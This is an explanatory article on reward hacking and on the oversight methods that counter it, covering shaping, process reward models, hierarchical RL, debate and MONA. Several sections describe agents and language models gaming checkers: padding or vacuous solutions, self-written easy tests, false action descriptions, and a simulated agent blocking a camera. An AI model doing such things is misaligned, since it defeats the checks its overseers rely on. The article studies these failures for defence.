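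Skalse and colleagues proved that the set of policies that come close to the best measured reward is safe only under the same strict conditions as the set of all policies. The same is true of policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic. A worker that keeps learning can add new behaviours to a list that was safe when the checker approved it. In these cases, the approval bound still limits the loss from any reversal, provided that d measures real worth and covers everything the worker may do.

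## Can an agent earn milestone rewards without doing the task?

Each milestone usually has its own reward, which the designer can get wrong. A courier rewarded at each of ten doorways, as well as for the delivery, may find ways to collect the doorway rewards without delivering anything. Agents have exploited milestone rewards like this since the 1990s, at first by moving in loops and more recently by padding mathematical solutions.

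### Riding in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that brought it nearer the goal. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

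An accurate value function does not prevent this. Suppose the courier earns 1 each time it passes a checkpoint, which it can circle in four steps, and 10 for a delivery 30 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

Circling: 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 24.4

Delivering: 10 × 0.99³⁰ = 7.4

A courier with better estimates will circle more reliably. The designer could prevent this by raising the reward for delivering above 33 here, or above 67 if the desk were 100 steps away. Long tasks are therefore especially vulnerable to a loop near the start.

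### A bonus the agent has to pay back

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher near the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over n steps, the discounted extras add up to

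[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens at every later state, so only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

On an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

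Suppose the designer replaces the checkpoint's reward of 1 with a potential that is 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. The agent then receives 0.99 for arriving at the checkpoint and −1 for leaving it. The −1 comes one step later, so it is worth −0.99 at the moment of arrival and cancels the reward for arriving. Circling is therefore worth 0, while delivering is still worth 7.4.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the state, the action and the next state will change the best policy in some task.

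Runs that end need more care, because an agent can stop while it still has the bonus. If the checkpoint had a potential of 10 and the courier could end its run there after four steps, it would keep 9.6, which is more than the 7.4 it would get for delivering. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential of every end state to zero.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people to pick two subgoals each in a four-room maze. With a potential that was high only at the subgoals, agents needed an average of 376 episodes to reach the goal in under 50 steps, compared with 54 without any shaping. Such a potential takes reward away as soon as the agent leaves a subgoal, which probably discourages it from moving on.

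Okudo and Yamada's potential is 0.01 times the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in order. They extended the proof to cover potentials that, like this one, depend on past states. The count never falls, so returning to a subgoal earns no new reward. Reaching the first subgoal earns 0.0099, and each step after that subtracts 0.0001 until the agent reaches the next subgoal. If it never does, these penalties eventually cancel the reward.

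With this potential, agents needed 36 episodes, but the improvement over no shaping was not statistically significant. Randomly placed subgoals did nearly as well, at 38 episodes, because about 65 per cent of random positions in the maze lay on a best route. Random subgoals were less useful to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and move a box. The arm's final success rate was 73 per cent with subgoals chosen by people, 63 per cent without shaping and 53 per cent with random subgoals, though these differences were not significant either.

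### What shaping cannot repair

Shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, so it doesn't correct any mistakes in that reward. If the courier's reward comes from the label scanner, throwing the parcel is still worth more than carrying it, because shaping changes both values by the same amount.

A completion test that the agent can pass without doing the work causes the same problem if the test determines the final reward. If the test affects only the potential, the agent later loses any reward it gains from a false pass, so false passes are not worth seeking in the long run. They can still mislead an agent early in training.

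Shaping also limits what a checker can achieve with milestones. Suppose the building manager adds a potential for reaching the ninth doorway with a dry parcel, but the final reward is the same for wet parcels. The potential may help the courier find a dry route sooner, but it cannot make the courier prefer that route in the end. To change the courier's goal, the manager has to add a reward that is not later subtracted, and the courier may then find ways to exploit it.

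### High scores for wrong answers

A *process reward model* is a learned model that scores each intermediate step of a solution. Developers use such models to train language models on mathematics, where each step can act as a small milestone. They often use the scores directly as reward, so the guarantee for shaping does not apply.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, with the score from a process reward model as the only reward. The first of the two reward models they tried, from Skywork, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its estimate after the last step was the reward. During training, this reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded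 3 to 4 per cent.

The experiment shows that the reward could rise almost to its maximum without a comparable rise in correct answers. It isn't evidence that the model lost an ability, because AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 3 to 4 per cent is about one problem, and a model this small would struggle with them under any reward.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the model had learned by having its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but this doesn't mean that the mathematics was right.

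*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports three other tricks, found while training a 7-billion-parameter model with checkers that judge each step and then the whole solution.

The first was appending, in which the model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a problem about a walk, when the correct answer was 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the checker gave the response full marks. Two of the three checkers were giving almost every response full marks within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

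The second was padding, in which the model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. This happened when 40 per cent of the reward came from the share of steps that the checker marked correct, and the rest from its verdict. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same correct answer both times. Padding also occurred under a different rule, which used the step judgements to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. As the solutions grew longer, the checker became worse at detecting mistakes in them.

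The third was merging, where the model put its whole solution into a single step. It did this under a different rule, which divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it, and they discuss penalties on the number of steps for the other two tricks. With the format rule in place, they trained a model using rewards from a checker that explained its judgements. When only the checker's final verdict counted, the model averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 per cent for a model rewarded by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Learned checkers can therefore be very useful, but the researchers had to see each trick before they could write a rule against it.

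### Scoring only the weakest step

Padding works because good steps can make up for bad ones. One remedy is to score the whole solution by its worst step. The table compares this rule with two others, for a checker that gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Share correct | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all correct | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten steps, two of them wrong | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
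| The same ten, plus twenty trivial steps | 28 | 0.93 | 0 |
| One sentence that makes no claim | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution above the correct one. Using the lowest step score instead prevents this, because extra steps can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. But this also rewards the model for writing as little as possible.

This happened with the second process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tried, from Qwen. It identifies the first error in a solution, and they used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because it contains no mistakes. Similarly, a courier that lost reward only for failed crossings could avoid every penalty by staying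 in the first room.

Taking the lowest score therefore needs a separate test that the agent has done the work, such as a correct final answer.

### Completion tests that accept too much

A completion test can also record a milestone that the agent never reached. These false positives do more harm when the agent can cause them easily. Suppose the courier can sometimes trigger a doorway sensor by swinging its parcel across the beam from a distance. Each attempt takes two steps and works one time in four, so the trick takes eight steps on average, while walking to the doorway takes ten. If the milestone reward is 1, the trick has a value of 0.925 and walking has a value of 0.904. Walking would be the better choice only if more than about 81 per cent of the attempts failed.

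A designer who tested the sensor only on ordinary crossings would not discover this trick, because a courier that just walks to the doorway never swings its parcel at the beam. The designer needs to know the error rate on the behaviour the agent will learn, but nobody has seen that behaviour when the test is written. Limiting the number of attempts, or penalising failed ones, would make the trick less attractive.

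Zheng and colleagues argue that their method for phone agents, ADMIRE, avoids the reward hacking that can occur when a model judges every step. A program compares text with milestones written beforehand, which makes the reward consistent and easy to inspect. But they did not directly test whether agents could game the reward.

The researchers tested how accurately the program matches text using 500 pairs labelled by people, each a milestone and a description of an action. The program agreed with the labels on 81.3 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o agreed on 85.4 per cent but took about 780 seconds, compared with 11 for the program, which matters when training needs a check at every step. The researchers do not report false positives separately. If half of the program's roughly 94 mistakes were false positives, it would have accepted about 19 per cent of the pairs that did not match. The false-positive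 rate in training may be lower, because the program compares each action only with the next milestone on the list.

The program also works only if the description of the action is true. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge for comparison, their instructions warned it about a case where the agent is described as tapping "Add" but the screenshot shows a tap on "delete". GPT-4o could catch this because it saw the screenshots, but the text-matching program would accept the description. An agent that writes its own descriptions could learn to describe the right action while doing something else.

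The published algorithm has another possible loophole. The last milestone remains the target after the agent reaches it, so every further match earns the reward again and adds to the count of milestones reached. In a failed run with four milestones, each step from the twelfth match onwards could earn slightly more than an ordinary step in a successful run. The code may prevent this, since the count is defined in the paper's text as the number of milestones achieved. There is no sign that an agent exploited the loophole.

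The results suggest that gaming the milestones was not a serious problem in these experiments. A separate program judged whether each task had succeeded. On one set of Android tasks, the larger model succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time with ADMIRE, compared with 36.2 per cent when GPT-4o judged every step. ADMIRE normally reduces the weight of the milestone rewards during training, but keeping it constant did not hurt performance, which would be surprising if the agents had learned to collect milestones instead of finishing tasks. Performance fell when the initial weight was tripled, and Zheng and colleagues think this was because the milestones were starting to outweigh the final goal.

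These experiments don't establish that checking milestones with a rule makes them hard to game. What the rule checks matters more than whether a rule is used. BEACON's rules check changes in a simulator, so an agent can satisfy "the object is hot" only by heating the object, unless the simulator has a bug. ADMIRE's rule checks a sentence about what the agent did. An agent may also reach correctly detected milestones and still fail the task, as Wang and colleagues found with their web tasks.

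A direct test would be to train agents for much longer, with larger milestone rewards, and track how often they reach every milestone but fail the task. If this became more common as training went on, the agents would probably be learning to game the milestones.

### Small payments, made once

Rewarding each milestone only once, as reward machines can, limits how much an agent can gain from a faulty test. If there are K milestones, each with a reward of at most b, an agent that fools every test but never finishes the task earns at most K × b. Finishing is the better plan whenever it is worth more than K × b.

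For example, a courier that earns 0.1 at each of ten doorways can collect at most 1 in total, even if every sensor is faulty. If a delivery earns 10 and the desk is 100 steps away, delivering is worth 3.7 at the start after discounting, so the courier is better off delivering. If each doorway earned 1 instead, fooling all the sensors could be worth up to 10, and the final reward would have to be over 27 to guarantee that delivering was better.

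This limit doesn't require anyone to know how the sensors might fail, but it assumes that the final reward is correct. It also compares finished plans, and a courier that has never reached the desk hasn't learned that a delivery earns a reward of 10. Until it learns this, it may keep collecting milestone rewards by fooling the sensors.

Milestone rewards may also be too small to guide learning, though they don't have to be large. Of the values Okudo and Yamada tried, the best potential per subgoal was one-hundredth of the final reward in both of their navigation tasks. In the four-room maze, a potential as large as the final reward could make learning worse.

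### Letting the final result decide

A designer can also limit step scores to cases where the final results give the agent nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this for GRPO, a common training method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

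VeriGate uses a form of *outcome gating*. It checks the final answers first and uses the step scores only when every final answer is wrong, to decide which attempts were more promising. If some answers are right and some are wrong, it reinforces the right ones.

When the gate is open, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same answer. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation. A trick that raises every sum in the group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same factor, therefore doesn't increase the reward. But a new trick will usually appear in only some of the answers, and those answers will be rewarded more than the rest. Padding could also work, because the first step of an answer with twenty good-looking steps gets a larger sum than the first step of an answer with ten.

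Agrawal and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on school-level problems (GSM8K) and two sets of competition problems (MATH-500 and AMC). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of the step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
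| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Rewarding the step scores alone did great damage, and adding the gate undid nearly all of it. The gated scores also improved on rewarding only the final answer, but by a much smaller margin, except on AMC. The damage is not inevitable, since for a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding the product of the step scores worked almost as well as rewarding the final answer, even without a gate.

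The gate gives the least protection on the hardest problems. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the problems in one training set and 83 per cent in a harder one. After one pass through the data, it still failed every attempt on 40 and 78 per cent. The same may happen to an agent on long tasks. An agent that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts and makes eight attempts at each task will fail all eight on about two thirds of tasks, and the step scores would then determine what it learns from them.

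Agrawal and colleagues also scored answers with a second process reward model that was not used in training. A model trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 from the checker used in training but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its answers were less closely fitted to one checker. Both models still got fewer than 2 per cent of the final answers right. A second checker can therefore help expose gaming, but a better score from it does not mean that the agent is solving more problems.

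Outcome gating also depends on a reliable test of the final result. An agent that tampers with that test, perhaps over several steps, will pass the gate too. If nobody can judge the final result, outcome gating cannot be used.

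## Can every subgoal pass its check while the whole plan goes wrong?

A plan can fail even if every completion test is correct. A courier may reach eight doorways and still not deliver its parcel, because it took a door that led the long way round or used up charge it needed later. If a plan has thousands of steps, people may not be able to find the wrong one.

### The nearest door

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives a simple example of the first problem. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends and a *pseudo-reward*, a number for how desirable each possible ending is. The agent uses the pseudo-reward only during training.

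MAXQ also splits the value function. If subtask i calls a smaller subtask a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V is the reward earned during a, and C is the reward from then until i ends. Suppose a taxi pays 1 for every action and earns 20 for a delivery. It needs 2 actions to fetch a passenger and 8 more to deliver them, so the whole task is worth −2 + 12, or 10. But when the taxi learns how to fetch a passenger, it counts only the −2. It can therefore learn this skill once and use it for every destination.

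A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may earn less reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the pseudo-reward is 0 for both doors. Suppose the robot starts three steps from the lower door and five from the upper one.

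| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The robot takes the lower door, like the agent that fetched coffee from the nearer counter. It makes this mistake wherever the lower door is nearer by one to three steps. A checker would have no reason to reject this, since the robot has left the room as quickly as possible.

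The loss may be small. In one simulated task, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as an agent without a hierarchy, provided each subtask ignored irrelevant details, and its best routes were about one step longer on average. But the robot can also get stuck forever. Suppose it can move in all four directions, and the subtask for the second room ends, as seems natural, when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most of that room, the nearest ending is a door back to the first room, so the robot goes back and forth, completing a subtask each time. Dietterich solves this by counting only the goal as success.

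To solve the two-door problem, the programmer can set the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the places beyond the doors. The robot then compares the full totals and takes the upper door. But someone has to know those values, and they are long-run estimates like the ones that caused trouble at the top level. If the programmer sets the lower door's pseudo-reward to −3, its total becomes 6 and the robot takes that door again. A worker that ignores what lies beyond the room avoids such errors, but it cannot tell which doors are useful.

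Naming the door in the subgoal is often simpler. If the subgoal is "leave by the upper door", the manager chooses the door and a checker can see that choice. Dietterich points out that the problem does not arise when a subtask can end in only one state, but a courier can arrive at one doorway in many different states.

### Arriving with too little charge

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, note that adding a fuel gauge to the taxi is enough to give each journey many possible exit states. The courier's battery has the same effect. Suppose it can cross each of its ten rooms in two ways:

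| Crossing | Steps | Charge used |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 12% |
| Slow | 12 | 8% |

A worker that is rewarded more for arriving sooner will always go fast. It reaches the eighth doorway with 4 per cent of its battery left and runs out in room nine. All eight doorway tests were correct, and no single crossing caused the failure.

The building manager could add battery charge to the completion test. If the courier must have at least 8 × (10 − n) per cent charge at the nth doorway, it needs at least 72 per cent at the first and 8 per cent at the ninth. It can then make up to five fast crossings and deliver in 110 steps, compared with 120 if it always goes slowly. The manager can easily check this condition with a gauge, but to set it, someone has to know how much charge the later rooms require.

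Marthi and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the manager gives the worker a value for each state in which the subtask can end. The worker adds this *exit value* to the reward it expects during the subtask. In a simulated taxi task, agents that ignored exit values took generous passengers to remote places slightly too often, which left the taxi badly placed for its next job.

Exit values can be hard to learn because they depend on everything that happens afterwards. But the worker can ignore most of the world, because the only variables that matter are those "the parent cares about and the child affects", as Marthi and colleagues put it. A taxi driver who owns shares does not need to check the stock market before turning left, because the turn does not affect share prices.

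A checker can use the same rule to write a richer exit condition by listing what a crossing can change and what later steps need, then testing whatever is on both lists. For the courier, this would include the battery and, if it cannot drive backwards, the direction it faces. It would not include scratches on the wall, because no later crossing depends on them. If the building manager cares about scratches, they have to add a separate check for them.

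### Does a subgoal come with a duty to the rest of the plan?

People rarely need such a list, because they usually know what a step is for. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. They would not mind if the oven melted once the cake was done. But if they have to go out for cocoa first, they will take care not to melt the oven or break the eggs while getting it, because they still need both. Getting cocoa is an *instrumental* goal, meaning it matters only because it serves another goal. According to Wentworth and Lorell, instrumental goals come with an implicit duty not to make the other steps much harder, and final goals do not.

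The duty is broader in a restaurant. A chef baking a cake does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to keep ingredients and tools available for many dishes. The chef should also put the eggs where the other chefs expect to find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building AI systems that have only subgoals of this kind and no final goal. They hope that such systems would be predictable and stay out of people's way, but this is a research idea that they have not yet formally defined or tested.

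One commenter on the post objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The commenter argued that an agent might not be so considerate towards people with other aims, and could turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only if this did not interfere with a wide range of other plans. It is still an open question whether protecting resources that are useful for most plans would also protect what people care about.

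The courier is a narrower case, because its worker and manager are parts of one agent. For the manager, reaching the ninth doorway is a step in the larger plan. But under reward hiding, the worker is rewarded just for arriving, so the doorway becomes its final goal. It then has no reason to protect the rest of the plan by saving charge or keeping the parcel dry.

Training can preserve some of the duty by counting the rewards from later doorways. A worker that runs out of charge in room nine loses the rewards for the last two doorways, so it has a reason to save charge. It still has no reason to keep the parcel dry, because a wet parcel does not stop it from reaching a doorway.

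The discussion of the post includes two ways to protect the rest of a plan. The agent can check each action against the final goal, but this requires a good long-run estimate, and the work of checking combinations of actions grows quickly. Alternatively, the designer can restrict the worker to local, reversible changes. This resembles attainable utility preservation, an earlier proposal to penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. A rule such as "put back anything you move" covers every room, even those nobody has planned for yet, and a person can check compliance without forecasting the whole delivery.

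The courier cannot recover the charge it uses, so its workers need a shared battery budget. Another commenter suggested that the manager set a penalty, measured in steps, for each percentage point of charge a worker uses. A fast crossing saves 2 steps and uses 4 extra points, so the worker will go slowly if the penalty is more than half a step per point. In a room where a fast crossing saves 6 steps for the same extra charge, the worker will go fast unless the penalty is above 1.5 steps per point. Workers can then share a battery sensibly without knowing the whole route. But if the manager's estimates lead it to set the penalty too low, the courier will run out of charge again.

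Giving a worker a stake in later steps can also backfire, because the worker may make the later checks easier to pass instead of making the later work easier. For example, an agent that writes tests for its own code then has a reason to write easy tests.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Someone who reviews the whole plan can catch some of these failures before the courier sets off. They could see from a floor plan that the robot can go back and forth between two rooms, and calculate that ten fast crossings need 120 per cent of a full charge. But reviewing a plan with thousands of steps is much harder.

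Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found this problem while testing *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. One debater splits its answer into smaller claims and the debate moves to one of them, repeating until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. In their tests, which used people as debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called such an argument *obfuscated*.

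One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is flawed. A reviewer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw. In the other 98 per cent of cases, every step the reviewer checks is sound, so the reviewer cannot tell the plan from a flawless one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the reviewer would have to check 950 steps.

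Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these were hard to distinguish from honest ones. Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 claims, each independently 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 55 per cent.

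Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish an answer only if the argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what each debater has to do. The *estimator* no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

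1. The *prover* answers the question and splits the answer into claims.
2. The estimator gives a joint forecast for the claims, which covers how likely each one is to be true and how their errors go together.
3. The prover picks one claim and bets that its estimated probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, for higher stakes each round, until a person judges the last one.

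The prover earns more when the estimate is further off, but only if it bets in the right direction. Suppose one of the 100 claims that a conclusion depends on is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can forecast that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 99 per cent probability of being true, but the conclusion has a probability of zero. A prover that cannot find the false claim will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so it earns almost nothing.

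A dishonest estimator could use the same forecast against a correct argument. If all 100 claims are true, each estimate is off by only one point, but the forecast for the conclusion is completely wrong. The honest prover therefore needs an argument in which small doubts cannot add up like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. If a conclusion needs the support of most studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

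An honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every claim in that argument. If every argument it can find is unstable, the method rejects even a correct answer. This failure is safe, but it makes the method less useful. A dishonest prover loses on average over many questions, but not necessarily on each one. A July 2026 correction fixed an error in the original definition of stability.

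The computing power the estimator needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one cannot be run because it requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protection against human judges' systematic errors to future work.

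### Which plans can people check by sampling?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. The prover says which claims are true. Its opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover is lying, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking another false claim.

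For a two-thirds majority, that chance is one in four. Over five rounds, it falls to 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. With 99 claims per round, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask people for their judgements. With these numbers, any such method that is right at least 90 per cent of the time needs at least 819 judgements.

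Sampling works better for checking that the courier's battery will last than for checking that it will reach the desk. To reach the desk, the courier must get through all ten rooms, so ρ is 10 and a single random check may have only a one in ten chance of finding the blocked room. For the battery, suppose the prover claims that each of the ten crossings will be slow. The courier has enough charge for five fast crossings, so the battery runs out only if at least six of the ten claims are false. If it does run out, one random check has at least a 60 per cent chance of finding a false claim, and ρ is about 1.7. Spare charge therefore makes the plan easier to check as well as safer.

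A second exit from every room would make the delivery more reliable but no easier to check this way. The plan would still fail if both exits from one room were blocked. Only two of the 20 claims about exits would then be false, so checking one claim at random would again have a one in ten chance of finding a false one.

Debate has not yet been shown to work where it is needed most, on "fuzzy" tasks that no program can grade. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models trained on feedback from other AI systems, leaves these tasks to future work.

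When every step must hold, a checker may have to examine them all, which is manageable for ten doorways but not for thousands of steps. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs that a computer can verify. But a formal proof can't establish that a corridor will be clear when the courier gets there.

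## Does it help to stop rewarding an agent for what follows the current subgoal?

A designer can take away an agent's reason to learn a flawed long plan even if nobody can find the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues try to do this with *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. The agent learns from each step only through the step's immediate reward and a checker's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the step will be. Training never credits the step with reward that arrives later. In their experiments, MONA stopped agents from learning hacks that ordinary training produced. But the method depends on the checker's forecasts, and it fails if those forecasts are based on seeing how things turn out.

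### Two objectives

In state s, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a with the largest total of present and expected future reward:

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the largest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the checker's approval. In practice, the designer can cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and use a standard training method.

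Take the courier that turns a corridor camera to the wall in room two so that it can throw its parcel in room ten. Suppose it reaches the camera 85 steps from the desk, turning the camera takes two steps, and throwing the parcel saves five. The table shows the value of each combination at that point.

| | Carry the parcel to the desk | Throw it in room ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera alone | 0.426 | 0 |
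| Turn the camera to the wall | 0.417 | 0.439 |

This is *multi-step reward hacking*, because neither step increases the reward without the other. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, such as when the courier throws a parcel in a building without cameras.

An ordinary courier learns to turn the camera because training credits that step with the later reward for throwing. Under MONA, the immediate reward at the camera is 0 whether or not the courier turns it, so the choice depends on approval. A building manager who has never heard of the throwing trick would forecast 0.426 for walking on and 0.417 for turning the camera, which would look like a pointless two-step delay. Training therefore favors walking on, and the manager doesn't have to work out why a courier might turn the camera.

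Approval serves a similar purpose to the exit values of Marthi and colleagues, which estimate what a worker's final state is worth for the rest of the task. However, a checker forecasts approval, while their agent learned exit values from later rewards. A checker can also approve of things that later rewards don't reflect, such as keeping the parcel dry.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. They define this as anything that the agent's action can affect and that can in turn affect the agent's objective. For an ordinary agent, this includes every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, it includes only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent's action can still change later rewards, but those rewards are not part of its objective for that action.

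The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to mislead the checker about the current step. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry out a multi-step hack, because the agent might take the first step for some other reason.

### Writing tests, then passing them

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, then the program itself. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

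This encourages the model to write easy tests. Suppose test scores have a weight of 0.1. If thorough tests score 1.0 and the program passes 70 per cent of them, the total is 0.1 + 0.7, or 0.80. If easy tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all, the total is 0.09 + 1, or 1.09. Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because their total is higher. MONA reinforces the thorough tests because it counts only the test scores at that step, and 0.10 is more than 0.09.

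The researchers trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500 others, with ten training runs for each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. Ordinary training produced a model that wrote correct but overly simple tests. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests. Both methods used the same scores, and both models tried easy tests during training. The methods differed only in whether they credited the program's reward to the test-writing step.

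In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan interviewed Lindner, one of the researchers, about these results. Lindner described a model that tested a counting program only on an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned zero. Filan asked why the MONA model did not do the same, since such tests are correct and should score just as well. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not try a scorer that judged correctness alone.

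Lindner considers this a fair imitation of a human checker, who would also find a trivial test odd. But MONA then needs a checker who at least slightly prefers the honest step. If easy and thorough tests both score 1.0, training doesn't push the model toward either, and the result depends on how the model behaved before training.

In another two-step task, on loan applications, ordinary training also produced a hack that an automated monitor missed, while MONA did not.

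### Blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler simulation to study longer tasks. An agent has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But the agent can first block the camera with a box, and then push both boxes into the hole. If pushing in one box takes 6 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the first and 1.80 for the second.

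The approval came from a policy that pushed in one box and stopped. A step earned more approval if it left that policy in a better position. Blocking the camera did not bring that policy closer to finishing, so it earned no extra approval.

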